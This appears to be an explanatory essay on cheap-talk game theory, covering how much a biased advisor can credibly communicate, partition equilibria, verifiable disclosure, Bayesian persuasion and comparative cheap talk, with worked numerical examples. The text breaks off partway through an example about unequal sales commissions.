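# When advice from a biased advisor can be believed

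## Why would anyone believe an advisor who has a stake in the answer?

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified. Most advice is of this kind. When a department head tells the finance office how much money a project needs, or a lobbyist tells a legislator what a bill will do, the speaker knows more than the person deciding and may want a somewhat different decision. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, complained that economists sometimes assumed such communication generally leads people to efficient outcomes, and at other times assumed nobody should believe a word of it. They thought both views were wrong. In the founding model, from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), an informed party advises an uninformed one whose interests partly overlap with its own. The informed party reveals, in effect,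 only which interval contains the truth.

A client asks her stockbroker how much of her savings to put into a certain fund. The broker has studied the fund and knows what share would suit her best, but she doesn't. That share, a number between 0 and 1, is the *state*. The broker is the *advisor* (economists usually write "sender") and the client is the *listener* ("receiver"). What he tells her is the *message*, and the share she then invests is the *action*. He earns a commission on what she buys, so he wants her to invest more than is best for her, but only up to a point, because a client who loses badly takes her account elsewhere. If he always wants her to invest 0.1 more than is best for her, his *bias*, written b, is 0.1.

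Analysts at real brokerages have this mixture of motives. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites studies of analysts whose firms also underwrite a company's shares, which means the firms earn fees for selling them to investors. These analysts tend to inflate their recommendations of the stock. They feel pressure to get clients to buy, but being accurate also improves their pay and reputation.

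### What the listener has to know

Before the broker speaks, the client has a view of how likely each state is, called her *prior*. After hearing him, she uses Bayes' rule to revise it into her *posterior*. Suppose half of all funds are good and half are bad, and the broker says "buy" for every good fund and for half of the bad ones. Out of 100 funds he recommends 75, of which 50 are good, so a client who hears "buy" should put the chance that the fund is good at two in three. If he says "hold", she can be sure the fund is bad. To work this out, she needs to know how his advice depends on what he has seen. If he recommended every fund, hearing "buy" would leave her estimate at one in two, the same as her prior.

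For this reason game theorists analyse whole strategies rather than single statements. The advisor's strategy is a rule that assigns a message to each state, possibly with some randomness, and the listener's strategy assigns an action to each message. In an *equilibrium*, as *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) defines it, the advisor sends only messages that serve him best given how the listener responds, and she takes the action that serves her best given her posterior belief. That belief must follow by Bayes' rule from the strategy he actually uses. The listener knows the advisor's bias and allows for it, so he never misleads her on average.

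Every cheap-talk game has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the advice conveys no information. Suppose the client ignores the broker and invests based on her prior alone. Then no message benefits him more than any other, so he may as well choose one at random. If he does, his message is unrelated to the state, so her posterior equals her prior and she is right to ignore him. The argument doesn't depend on the broker's bias, so, as Sobel points out, communication can break down completely even between two people with identical interests.

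In the model, an honest broker cannot break the deadlock by saying something unusual. In a babbling equilibrium he may already be using every available phrase at random, which leaves no unused phrase to catch the listener's attention. In other signalling models, theorists can often single out one equilibrium by restricting what the listener may infer from a message she did not expect. Sobel shows that such restrictions do not eliminate any equilibria in cheap talk, because one can rewrite any equilibrium so that every message is in use. Babbling is therefore always possible, and the remaining question is whether an informative equilibrium also exists.

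### How large a bias honesty survives

The smallest example that gives an answer, with numbers chosen for illustration, has two equally likely states, 0 and 1. The listener wants her action a to equal the state s, and loses (a − s)². The advisor wants her action to equal s + b, where b is positive, and loses (a − s − b)². Suppose he reports the state truthfully and she believes him, choosing 0 or 1 to match. We can then check whether he would rather lie.

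In state 1 he would not. He wants 1 + b, and the truth already gets him 1, the highest action she will take. In state 0 he wants b. The truth brings action 0 and costs him b²; the lie brings action 1 and costs him (1 − b)². He keeps to the truth as long as

b² ≤ (1 − b)², which simplifies to b ≤ 1/2.

With a bias of b = 0.3, the advisor's loss is 0.09 if he tells the truth and 0.49 if he lies, so he tells the truth. With b = 0.6, his loss is 0.36 from the truth and only 0.16 from the lie, so he lies. He chooses the smaller loss in both cases, without regard to conscience. A mildly biased advisor would mislead the listener slightly if he could, but the only lie available moves her by a whole unit, which leaves her further from where he wants her than the truth does.

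When b is above 1/2, only babbling is possible. In state 1 the advisor sends whatever message produces the highest action, so a message that produces any lower action can come only from state 0, and the listener answers it with action 0. The highest action cannot exceed 1, so with b above 1/2 it is closer to b than 0 is. The advisor in state 0 therefore also sends the message that produces the highest action.

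This hurts the advisor too. A listener who learns nothing chooses 1/2 and has a loss of 1/4. The advisor's expected loss is then 1/4 + b², compared with b² under honest reporting. With b = 0.6, these losses are 0.61 and 0.36. Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (2024) gives the general result for squared losses, which is that the listener's expected loss is the variance that remains after she hears the message, and the advisor's is that variance plus the constant b². Both therefore rank equilibria the same way, preferring more informative ones. Before learning the state, the advisor with b = 0.6 would gladly promise to be honest, but the listener knows that he would break the promise if he saw that the state was 0.

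Now let the states lie a distance d apart, at 0, d, 2d and so on. The smallest upward lie moves the action from s to s + d. The truth misses the advisor's target by b, and the lie misses it by d − b (if b is smaller than d), so he prefers the truth when b ≤ d − b, or

b ≤ d/2.

If the bias is at most half the gap d between neighboring states, the advisor gains nothing by claiming the next state up. Larger upward lies overshoot the response he wants by more, and downward lies move the listener away from it, so no other lies need checking. The two-state case is d = 1. Wolitzky gives an example with states at 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 and a bias of 3/16. This exceeds the limit of 1/8, so full revelation fails. In state 0, the advisor's loss is (3/16)² if he tells the truth but only (1/16)², a ninth as much, if he claims 1/4. If the four states are equally likely, though, he can still credibly say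 whether the state is 0 or one of the other three. The listener responds with 0 or 1/2, and in state 0 the advisor wants 3/16, which is closer to 0.

When the client can invest any fraction of her savings in a fund, and any fraction might be right, the states form a continuum and the limit d/2 shrinks to zero. Any positive bias then rules out *full revelation*, in which the client can recover the exact state from the advisor's message and acts on it. If she could, an advisor who sees s would send the message that belongs to s + b and get exactly the action he wants. A broker with a bias of 0.01 who sees 0.40 would send the message for 0.41. Discounting for expected exaggeration does not help the client, because as long as she can still work out the exact state after the discount, the broker can choose the message that she will decode as 0.41.

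### When talk is costly, provable or bound by a rule

That result depends on messages being free to send, impossible to verify and unconstrained by any earlier promise. Economists have separate models for cases where one of these conditions doesn't hold, and the results differ a good deal.

A costly message can reveal information when cheap talk cannot. In the standard example, which Sobel takes from Michael Spence's work on the job market, a worker knows her own ability but an employer does not. Cheap talk would be worthless because every worker wants a higher wage and would claim to be able. Education can reveal ability if able workers find it easier. Suppose employers pay 2 for an able worker and 1 for a less able one, and the effort of getting a degree is equivalent to losing 0.5 in wages for the able worker and 1.5 for the less able one. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a degree, the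 able worker gets one and nets 1.5. The less able worker does not, because she would net 0.5 with a degree and gets 1 without it. The employer can then infer ability from the degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. If the effort were equivalent to 0.5 for everyone, all workers would get a degree and the employer would learn nothing. The able worker's 1.5 is still less than the 2 she would get if the employer could see her ability. Sobel shows that in the standard model every type but the lowest bears a wasteful cost of this sort.

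In models of *verifiable disclosure*, the advisor can withhold facts but cannot fake them. This line of work began with Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and a paper by Paul Milgrom the same year, and its central result is nearly the opposite of babbling. Suppose a seller's product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal odds, and the buyer pays the quality she expects. If every seller kept silent, she would pay 2.5, so a seller with a 4 shows his test certificate. The average quality among silent sellers is then 2, so a seller with a 3 shows his too. That lowers the average to 1.5, so a seller with a 2 does the same. Only a seller with a 1 has no reason to disclose, and the buyer can infer his quality from his silence. She therefore learns the quality of the product in every case, whereas cheap talk would have told her nothing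 useful.

The unravelling needs two conditions that often fail. Sobel notes that seller and buyer must agree on which news is better. The buyer must also be confident that the seller has the evidence. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces high quality when he can prove it and otherwise says nothing, so the buyer can't tell bad results from inconclusive ones. Suppose quality is 1 or 0 with equal odds and one test in five is inconclusive, whatever the quality. Out of 100 sellers, 40 then have a bad result and 20 an inconclusive one, and all 60 stay silent. Ten of those 60 have a good product, so a rational buyer will pay a silent seller one sixth instead of nothing.

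Kartik treats cheap talk and verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a scale, with most real communication in between, because lying is usually possible but has some downside for the liar.

An advisor can also make a *commitment*, which means that he fixes a reporting rule before he sees the state, and the listener knows the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Thirty per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report every result in full.

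If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. To the judge, the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is exactly one half, which is just enough to convict, so she convicts all 60. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a judge who is indifferent does what the prosecutor prefers.) The judge knows that he designed the investigation to produce convictions, but she would do no better by ignoring it.

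The same courtroom shows how much turns on what the prosecutor can bind himself to or prove. Strip him of the reporting duty, so that he learns the truth privately and may say anything, and he will call every defendant guilty; the judge then acquits them all. Give him proof of guilt whenever guilt exists, which he may hold back but cannot forge, and he produces it each time. By simple counting, the outcomes for 100 defendants are these:

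| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything, at no cost (cheap talk) | 0 | 70 |
| Withhold proof but not fake it (disclosure) | 30 | 100 |
| Fix the investigation and report its result (commitment) | 60 | 70 |

The prosecutor wins twice as many convictions with commitment as with proof, but the judge is right exactly as often as if she had heard nothing. An advisor's words can therefore be credible, in the sense that a rational listener acts on them, without helping the listener.

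Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that no other form of communication could benefit the advisor more than commitment does. They defend the assumption of commitment with cases in which outside rules bind the advisor. Prosecutors in the United States must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and the major medical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. If the rule holds only sometimes, the advisor has partial commitment. In the central-bank example of *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a firm reads a report without knowing whether the bank followed its official procedure or let a political leader dictate the text. The leader has the same power to commit as the prosecutor if the bank always follows the procedure, but the report is cheap talk if the bank never does.

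## How much can a biased advisor credibly say?

Without proof or a binding rule, the broker and his client are back to cheap talk. If she can invest any share of her savings, even a tiny bias rules out full revelation, and babbling is always possible. Crawford and Sobel showed that between these extremes, the advisor can credibly say only which of several intervals contains the state, and his bias limits how many intervals he can tell apart. When every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely and both parties have squared losses, a bias of 0.04 allows at most four intervals. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, the whole range, so the client learns nothing.

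### Why advice comes in intervals

The theorem holds for many kinds of losses besides squared ones. It assumes that the state lies between 0 and 1, and that the listener knows how likely each value is. In every state, each party has one best action and loses more the further the action taken is from it. Both parties' best actions rise with the state, and the advisor's is always above the listener's. (If it is always below, the results hold in mirror image.) Under these assumptions, there is a maximum number, N*, of different actions the listener can take in equilibrium. For every whole number from 1 to N*, some equilibrium has exactly that many actions. In each equilibrium, the states that lead to the same action form one unbroken interval, or *cell*, so economists call this a *partition equilibrium*.

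Squared losses make the reason easy to see. Suppose some messages lead the client to invest 0.2 and others lead her to invest 0.6. In state s, a broker with a bias of 0.04 wants her to invest s + 0.04, so he picks whichever of the two actions is closer to that. The midpoint between them is 0.4, so he prefers 0.2 in every state below 0.36 and 0.6 in every state above it. The states that produce the lower action therefore all lie below those that produce the higher one. The same is true of any pair of actions, so the states that produce each action form an interval.

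Any two equilibrium actions must also be at least 2b apart, so only a limited number of them fit between 0 and 1. To see why, let t be the state in which the advisor is indifferent between a lower and a higher action. The listener takes the lower action only when the state is t or less, so that action cannot exceed t. It is therefore at least b below t + b, the action the advisor wants. Since the advisor is indifferent, the higher action must be as far above t + b as the lower action is below it. Wolitzky gives a version of this argument for the general payoffs in the theorem.

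The theorem holds, but its original proof had a flaw. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a counterexample to some of the proof's statements and supplied a correct proof. According to Wolitzky, the error was in the step meant to show that if an equilibrium with N cells exists, so does one with N − 1.

The advisor can name an exact figure instead of an interval. If he picks the figure at random from the interval that contains the true state, the client, who knows his strategy, learns only which interval that is. "Put in 31 per cent" and "put in 44 per cent" then mean the same thing if both figures are in the same interval.

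### How long the cells are

With a uniform prior and squared losses, simple algebra gives the exact boundaries, t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂, ..., t_N = 1. A listener who learns that the state is between two neighboring boundaries chooses the midpoint of that cell, because the midpoint is the average of the states in it.

Now take an advisor who sees a state exactly on the boundary t_i. He must be indifferent between reporting the cell below and the cell above. If he strictly preferred one of them, so would an advisor in a state just across the boundary, who would then send the wrong report. He wants the action t_i + b, so that point must be equally far from both midpoints:

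(t_i + b) − (t_{i−1} + t_i)/2 = (t_i + t_{i+1})/2 − (t_i + b).

The left side is half the length of the lower cell plus b. The right side is half the length of the upper cell minus b. Writing L_i for the length of the lower cell and L_{i+1} for the length of the upper one, we get

L_i/2 + b = L_{i+1}/2 − b, and so L_{i+1} = L_i + 4b.

Each cell is 4b longer than the one before. If the lowest has length L₁, the N cells together have length N·L₁ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)), which equals N·L₁ + 2bN(N − 1). This total must be 1, so

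L₁ = 1/N − 2b(N − 1).

A partition with N cells exists only if L₁ is positive, which means 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Solving for N shows that it must be smaller than 1/2 + (1/2)·√(1 + 2/b). The largest whole number that satisfies this is

N* = ⌈−1/2 + (1/2)·√(1 + 2/b)⌉,

where the half-brackets are the *ceiling* sign and mean "round up to the next whole number, unless it is whole already". Leaving them out changes the answer. With b = 0.04 the expression inside is about 3.07, which most people would round to 3, but the correct number of cells is 4.

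To check, 2 × 0.04 × 4 × 3 is 0.96, which is below 1, while the same product for five cells is 1.6. With four cells, L₁ is 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01. Each later cell is 0.16 longer, so the full partition looks like this:

| The state is between | Length of the cell | The listener's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 and 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.095 |
| 0.18 and 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.345 |
| 0.51 and 1 | 0.49 | 0.755 |

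A broker who sees that the state is 0.50 wants the client to invest 0.54. If he truthfully reports the third cell, she invests 0.345, which is 0.195 less than he wants. If he reports the top cell, she invests 0.755, which is 0.215 more than he wants. He therefore reports truthfully, because that brings her investment slightly closer to 0.54. In state 0.51, both reports would miss the amount he wants by 0.205.

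The cells get longer in the direction of the bias. This broker can tell his client that the right share is under 1 per cent of her savings, but at the other end he can say only that it is over about half. He is always tempted to claim a slightly higher state than the true one. He doesn't, only because the next cell is wide and its midpoint is so far away that claiming it would push the client further than he wants her to go. If a cell at the top were narrow, claiming it would move her up only a little, and he would do it. He is not tempted to understate, because that would move her away from where he wants her.

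Advice carries information only if there are at least two cells. With N = 2, the lower cell has length 1/2 − 2b, which reaches zero at b = 1/4. At that bias, an advisor who sees state 0 wants the listener to choose 1/4. She would choose 0 if he revealed the state and 1/2 if she learned nothing, and these are equally far from what he wants. With any larger bias, he would rather she learned nothing than that she knew the state was 0.

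### What the advice is worth

Within a cell of length L, the state has a variance of L²/12, and it falls in that cell with probability L. The listener's expected loss is therefore the sum of L³/12 over all the cells. Because the lengths rise in equal steps, we can write each one as 1/N plus a deviation. The deviations cancel out, and so do their cubes. Their squares add up to 4b²N(N² − 1)/3. The sum then simplifies to

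1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose with N cells of equal length, and the second is the extra cost of their unequal lengths. For b = 0.04 and four cells, these are 0.0052 and 0.0080, for a total of 0.0132. Under babbling N is 1 and the loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. The broker's advice removes about 84 per cent of the client's expected loss, even though he can never be more specific than one of four cells. (If she let him make the investment himself, she would lose only b², or 0.0016.)

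The same formulas show how the advice deteriorates as the bias grows:

| Bias | Largest number of cells | Longest cell | Listener's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.087 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.490 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.653 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.740 | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 |

The cell counts for 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12 match those in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses them as a yardstick for advice from language models.

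For small biases the loss is close to b/3, so halving the bias roughly halves the loss. The longest cell shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the bias. With a bias of only 0.01, the advisor still has to group together all values above about 0.74.

The number of cells is a crude measure of how much the listener learns. At b = 0.04 there are also equilibria with one, two and three cells, and the same formulas give the losses in each:

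| Cells | Lengths | Listener's loss | Advisor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0849 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.0224 | 0.0240 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.333, 0.493 | 0.0135 | 0.0151 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |

Most of the benefit comes from having two cells instead of one. The fourth cell is so small that the advisor uses it once in a hundred times, and adding it lowers the loss by only 0.0003.

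In every row the advisor loses b² = 0.0016 more than the listener. With squared losses this gap is always the same, because the listener responds to each message with the mean of the states it might indicate, so the advisor can't push her actions upwards on average. He can affect only how far her actions are from the state, which hurts both of them equally. So before he sees the state, he too wants the equilibrium with four cells.

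### Which of the four equilibria?

The theory nevertheless allows all four equilibria, including the one in which communication fails completely, and this is a serious gap in its prediction. Crawford and Sobel's best-known conclusion, that advice is more informative when the parties' interests are closer, assumes that the parties coordinate on the equilibrium with the most cells. Without that assumption, a broker and client who babble at b = 0.12 may go on babbling at b = 0.01. N* is only an upper limit unless there is some reason to expect the most informative equilibrium.

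Some of the multiplicity of equilibria is harmless. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) point out in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* that a white house is *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw. The predictions are the same as long as speakers of both languages classify the same houses as white and their listeners know it. But we still need to explain why the parties should end up with four cells rather than one.

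Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, are not convinced that both sides will settle on four cells just because both prefer four. The advisor speaks after he has seen the state, and by then he may prefer less communication. Suppose the state is 0.46 and b is 0.04. The advisor wants the action 0.5, which is what a listener who ignores him will choose. In the four-cell equilibrium, the listener chooses 0.345.

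In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993), Farrell assumes that the advisor and the listener share a language in which some unused statement is always available, and that the listener understands its literal meaning. She should believe it if the advisors who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom the statement is true. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no unused statement meets this condition.

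Babbling fails this test at b = 0.04. Suppose the advisor says, "The state is below 0.28." If the listener believes him, she chooses 0.14 instead of 0.5. An advisor in state 0.28 wants 0.32, which is halfway between those two choices, so he is indifferent. Advisors in lower states gain from the claim and those in higher states lose, so the claim is credible.

The four-cell equilibrium fails too. Suppose the advisor says that the state is above 0.783. A listener who believes him chooses about 0.892, whereas the listener chooses 0.755 after the report "above 0.51". An advisor in state 0.783 wants 0.823, which is again halfway between the two choices, so the advisor gains from the claim exactly when the state is higher than 0.783. The equilibria with two and three cells fail in the same way. Chen and colleagues note that in the uniform case with squared losses, if there is more than one equilibrium,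 none of them passes.

A statement can pass Farrell's test when it is new and stop being credible once people are used to it. If advisors in states above 0.783 regularly made the new claim, the old report "above 0.51" would come to mean "between 0.51 and 0.783", and the listener would respond to it by choosing about 0.647. An advisor in state 0.78 would then want to make the new claim too, although it would be false for him. The test does have some predictive value in simpler games. In the experiments in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games* (Lai and Lim, 2018), people played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof.

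Chen and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, which they call *no incentive to separate*. An advisor who sees the lowest state must do at least as well in equilibrium as he would if the listener knew the state. Otherwise he would want to reveal that the state is the lowest, and this seems easy to believe from someone who normally exaggerates.

At b = 0.04, an advisor in state 0 wants the action 0.04. If the listener knew the state she would choose 0, so he would miss his target by 0.04. Any equilibrium that makes him miss by more fails the requirement:

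| Cells | Action in state 0 | Distance from 0.04 | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | No |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.17 | No |
| 3 | 0.087 | 0.047 | No |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Yes |

The requirement removes every equilibrium except the one with the most cells. The advisor in state 0 wants to confess whenever the lowest cell is longer than 4b. In an equilibrium with N cells, the lowest cell has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which exceeds 4b exactly when an equilibrium with N + 1 cells also exists.

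The advisor faces no penalty for lying, so the listener needs a reason to believe the confession. One that Chen and colleagues offer is that the advisor may be able to prove that the state is no higher than it is. For example, a committee that meets behind closed doors might want the public to think it deliberated for longer than it did. It cannot prove that it spent the whole time deliberating, but the time of its announcement puts an upper limit on how long it took. Such proof does not help an advisor exaggerate, but it does allow the advisor in the lowest state to identify himself. It therefore eliminates every equilibrium in which he would want to do so, without creating any new ones. Proof that the state is no *lower* than claimed would have a much larger effect, because it would set off the same unravelling as in the models of verifiable disclosure.

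Chen and colleagues also consider small departures from the model. In one, there is a slight chance that the advisor always tells the truth and a slight chance that the listener takes every message literally. In another, the advisor slightly dislikes lying. As these departures shrink to zero, the equilibria approach ones in which an advisor in the lowest state would not gain by revealing it. This result requires assuming that advisors never send lower messages in higher states and, when the advisor dislikes lying, that listeners never respond to a higher message with a lower action. Without some such restriction, the argument can fail. In a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, any equilibrium of the original game can be the limit of equilibria in the game with a slight chance of honest advisors and credulous listeners.

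Gordon and colleagues also build on the idea that messages have an agreed order. Their simplest example has two equally likely states, low and high, and two parties with identical interests who each get 2 if the action matches the state and nothing otherwise. If the advisor may use the words "low" and "high" in their normal sense or reversed, and the listener may interpret them either way, there is an equilibrium in which both choose at random between the two usages, communicate nothing and earn 1 each on average. If the reversed usage is ruled out, reporting the state correctly is never worse than any other strategy, and it is better if the listener follows the advice. Likewise, following the advice is never worse than any other strategy, and it is better if the advisor reports the state correctly. The two therefore communicate perfectly if neither uses a strategy that is never better and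 sometimes worse than another.

The Crawford–Sobel game requires many rounds of this elimination, but under a regularity condition that the uniform case satisfies, the process again leaves only the equilibrium with the most cells. Gordon and colleagues get the same result by assuming that each party repeatedly adjusts to what the other did last. With an upward bias, the surviving equilibrium uses only the highest messages available. A broker who has ten grades of recommendation but can credibly distinguish only four will use the top four. His language is exaggerated, but his advice is still informative because the client knows what each grade means.

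All of this assumes that words already have a meaning, or at least an order, before the parties start talking, which the basic model does not include. That is a mild assumption for a broker and a client who speak the same language, and it makes the most informative equilibrium a reasonable prediction. The case for that prediction is much weaker when the parties have only arbitrary signals and no shared history. The upper limit on the number of cells doesn't depend on this assumption, but it applies only to a single advisor who speaks once, without a mediator.

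### Beyond the uniform case

The exact cell lengths hold only for a uniform prior and squared losses, but the interval structure and the limit on the number of cells are more general. Szalay (2012), in *Strategic information transmission and stochastic orders*, restates both results for any smooth prior that gives every state some weight, and for a bias that varies with the state, provided the advisor always wants a higher action than the listener.

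If the bias changes direction, the limit on the number of cells can disappear. Suppose the advisor wants less than the listener in low states and more than she does in high ones. For example, a broker might think his client invests too little in good funds and too much in bad ones. Szalay cites a result by Sidartha Gordon that equilibria with any number of cells exist in this case. The advisor's and listener's interests coincide at some state in between, and the cells near that state can be very short.

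*Non-Uniqueness of Equilibria in One-Shot Games of Strategic Communication* shows that even when the direction of bias is constant, several equilibria can have the same number of cells. Crawford and Sobel ruled this out with a regularity condition. If a partition is built from the bottom by choosing the first boundary and letting the advisor's indifference determine the rest, a higher first boundary must always lead to higher later ones. Under this condition, there is one equilibrium for each number of cells, and both parties' expected payoffs rise with that number. When the condition does not hold, the requirement of Chen and colleagues may also leave several equilibria. In their example, the states 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally likely and the bias is below 1/4. Babbling fails the requirement, but full revelation and an equilibrium in which the advisor says only whether the state is 0 both meet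 it.

Szalay found a condition on the prior that is easier to check. With squared losses for both parties and a constant bias, there is only one equilibrium for each number of cells if the logarithm of the prior density is concave. This condition holds for the uniform distribution, the truncated normal and many other common distributions. He also showed that if the prior shifts towards higher states in a suitable sense, all the boundaries and the listener's actions rise.

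That shift can reverse the pattern in which reports are vaguer in the direction of the bias. Suppose the density rises in proportion to the state, so that 0.8 is twice as likely as 0.4. With b = 0.04, the boundary between the cells in the two-cell equilibrium moves from 0.42 to about 0.53, which makes the upper cell the shorter one. The listener's average estimate for each cell is no longer at its midpoint, so we can't compare lengths to work out how far she will move. With squared losses, the action above a boundary is 2b further from it than the action below, whatever the prior.

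Economists often conclude from the model that a small conflict of interest generally permits very precise communication, but Dilmé (2018), in *Skewed Information Transmission*, found an important exception. His two parties agree about the best action in every state but disagree about which mistakes are worse. In one of his applications, two division managers at a firm both want to maximise profit, but one worries more about producing too much and the other about producing too little.

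In a simple case, the listener's loss is proportional to the size of her mistake, in either direction. The advisor's loss is too, except that an action that is too high hurts him half as much as one that is too low by the same amount. On a boundary between two cells, he is indifferent when the upper action is twice as far away as the lower one. With a uniform prior, each cell must therefore be twice as long as the one below it. If there are four cells, their lengths are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15 of the range. Any number of cells is possible, but the top one always covers more than half of the range.

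Since the two parties agree on the best action, there is also an equilibrium with full revelation. But Dilmé shows that if the advisor observes the state with even a tiny error, or also has even a tiny bias, all equilibria are coarse. Crawford and Sobel's model behaves differently because it assumes smooth losses. A smooth loss curve is nearly symmetric very close to its lowest point, so small mistakes in either direction cause about the same loss. Dilmé's curves have a sharp corner there, so the losses stay asymmetric however small the mistake. A client who wants to know how precise her broker can be should therefore ask how much he would like her to invest, and also what he loses if she invests too much and if she invests too little.

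## Can an advisor who always wants the sale still inform the buyer?

The broker in the earlier examples stays honest because he doesn't want his client to invest too much. A salesman on commission may want the sale whether the product is good or bad, so he has no such reason to avoid exaggerating. Economists call preferences like his *state-independent*, and say he has *transparent motives* when the listener knows those preferences.

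Suppose the advisor has one camera to sell and can say anything about it. He would use the most persuasive phrase however good or bad the camera was, so the buyer would learn nothing from his praise and would buy as often as if he had said nothing.

### Two cameras

Now suppose the advisor sells two cameras, A and B, and earns the same commission on either. Each camera's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the two values are independent. Only the advisor knows them. The buyer can also walk away. Only she knows what that is worth to her, and it too is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) works through this case. Without advice, she expects a value of 1/2 from either camera, so she buys half the time.

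Suppose he tells her which camera is better and she believes him. The better of the two values is below x only if both are, which has probability x², so the better value averages 2/3. The worse one averages 1/3. She therefore buys the camera he names with probability 2/3, whichever one it is, so he gains nothing by naming the wrong one. Praise for A is credible here because it also tells her that B is worse.

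The advisor and the buyer both gain from the comparison. He sells more often, even when both cameras are poor. If she expects the better-looking camera to be worth v, her average payoff is (1 + v²)/2, allowing for her freedom to walk away. Her payoff is 0.625 without advice and 0.722 with it. It would be 0.75 if she could see both values herself, so the comparison gives her about 78 per cent of the gain from full information. He can't credibly tell her that both cameras are excellent, because if buyers believed that, he would say it to all of them.

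The salesman does equally well by lying or telling the truth, so he has no reason to prefer the truth. Chung and Harbaugh's *Biased Recommendations from Biased and Unbiased Experts* (2019) supplies one by assuming that salesmen dislike lying by differing amounts, which may all be tiny. With equal commissions, telling the truth is then strictly better for him. This rules out the babbling equilibrium, in which his advice carries no information, and leaves only one equilibrium in their version of the game.

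### Lopsided interests

The comparison was easy because the two cameras were interchangeable. Chakraborty and Harbaugh relied on near-symmetry of this kind in a 2007 paper, but their later theorem doesn't need it. The theorem shows that some credible comparison always exists if there are at least two unknowns, the prior rules out no combination of their values, and the advisor's payoff depends only on the listener's estimates. The payoff must also change continuously with those estimates, and the listener must know what the payoff is.

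One of their examples is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. It wants its audience to take both seriously, but gains four times as much from the first. The possibilities form a square, with the first scandal's seriousness along the bottom and the second's up the side. A line through the centre divides the square in two, and the network reports which side the truth is on. For most lines, the network prefers one report to the other. Turning the line through 180 degrees swaps the two sides and so reverses the network's preference. At some angle in between, the network must be indifferent between the two reports, so it has no reason to lie. With only one unknown, the line shrinks to a point on a scale, which can't be turned to make the network indifferent.

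If each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, we can calculate the angle. The network plays up the second scandal whenever its seriousness is above 0.32 plus 0.36 times that of the first. The audience responds like this:

| The network plays up | Estimate for the first scandal | Estimate for the second | Network's payoff (4 × first + second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
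| The second | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

The audience barely reacts when the network plays up the scandal it is known to prefer. It reacts strongly to the other one.

The network's payoff is also 2.5 if it says nothing, so an advisor doesn't always gain from credible talk. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that he gains if he prefers one high and one low estimate to two middling ones, as the salesman does, and loses if he prefers the middling ones. They apply this to a seller who tells bidders in an auction whether an object's short-run or long-run value is greater. The information raises the bid of whoever cares most about the greater value, but it also spreads the bids out. In their example with uniform distributions, the expected price without talk is 1/2. With talk, it is 4/9 for two bidders, 1/2 for three and 8/15 for four.

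Better information can leave every member of a group worse off, although it can't hurt a single listener. Suppose a defence lawyer faces two jurors who must both vote to convict. One cares whether the defendant is guilty and the other whether he deserves punishment, and each has a private threshold for voting to convict. With uniform priors and thresholds, they convict a quarter of the time if the lawyer stays silent. If the lawyer says which half of the case is weaker, the jurors' estimates become 2/3 and 1/3, and the probability of conviction falls to 2/9. Each juror is worse off on average, because the other's doubts block convictions he wanted.

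### A bigger commission on one camera

Chung and Harbaugh use a simpler game to study unequal commissions. One camera is worth 1 to the buyer and the other is worth nothing, and each is equally likely to be the good one. Walking away is still worth a random amount between 0 and 1, so the probability that the buyer accepts a recommendation equals the probability that it is right.

Suppose A pays the salesman $15 and B pays $10. If the buyer trusted him completely, he would name A every time. In equilibrium, she has to trust "A" less, until both recommendations earn him the same on average:

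15 × (probability that she accepts "A") = 10 × (probability that she accepts "B").

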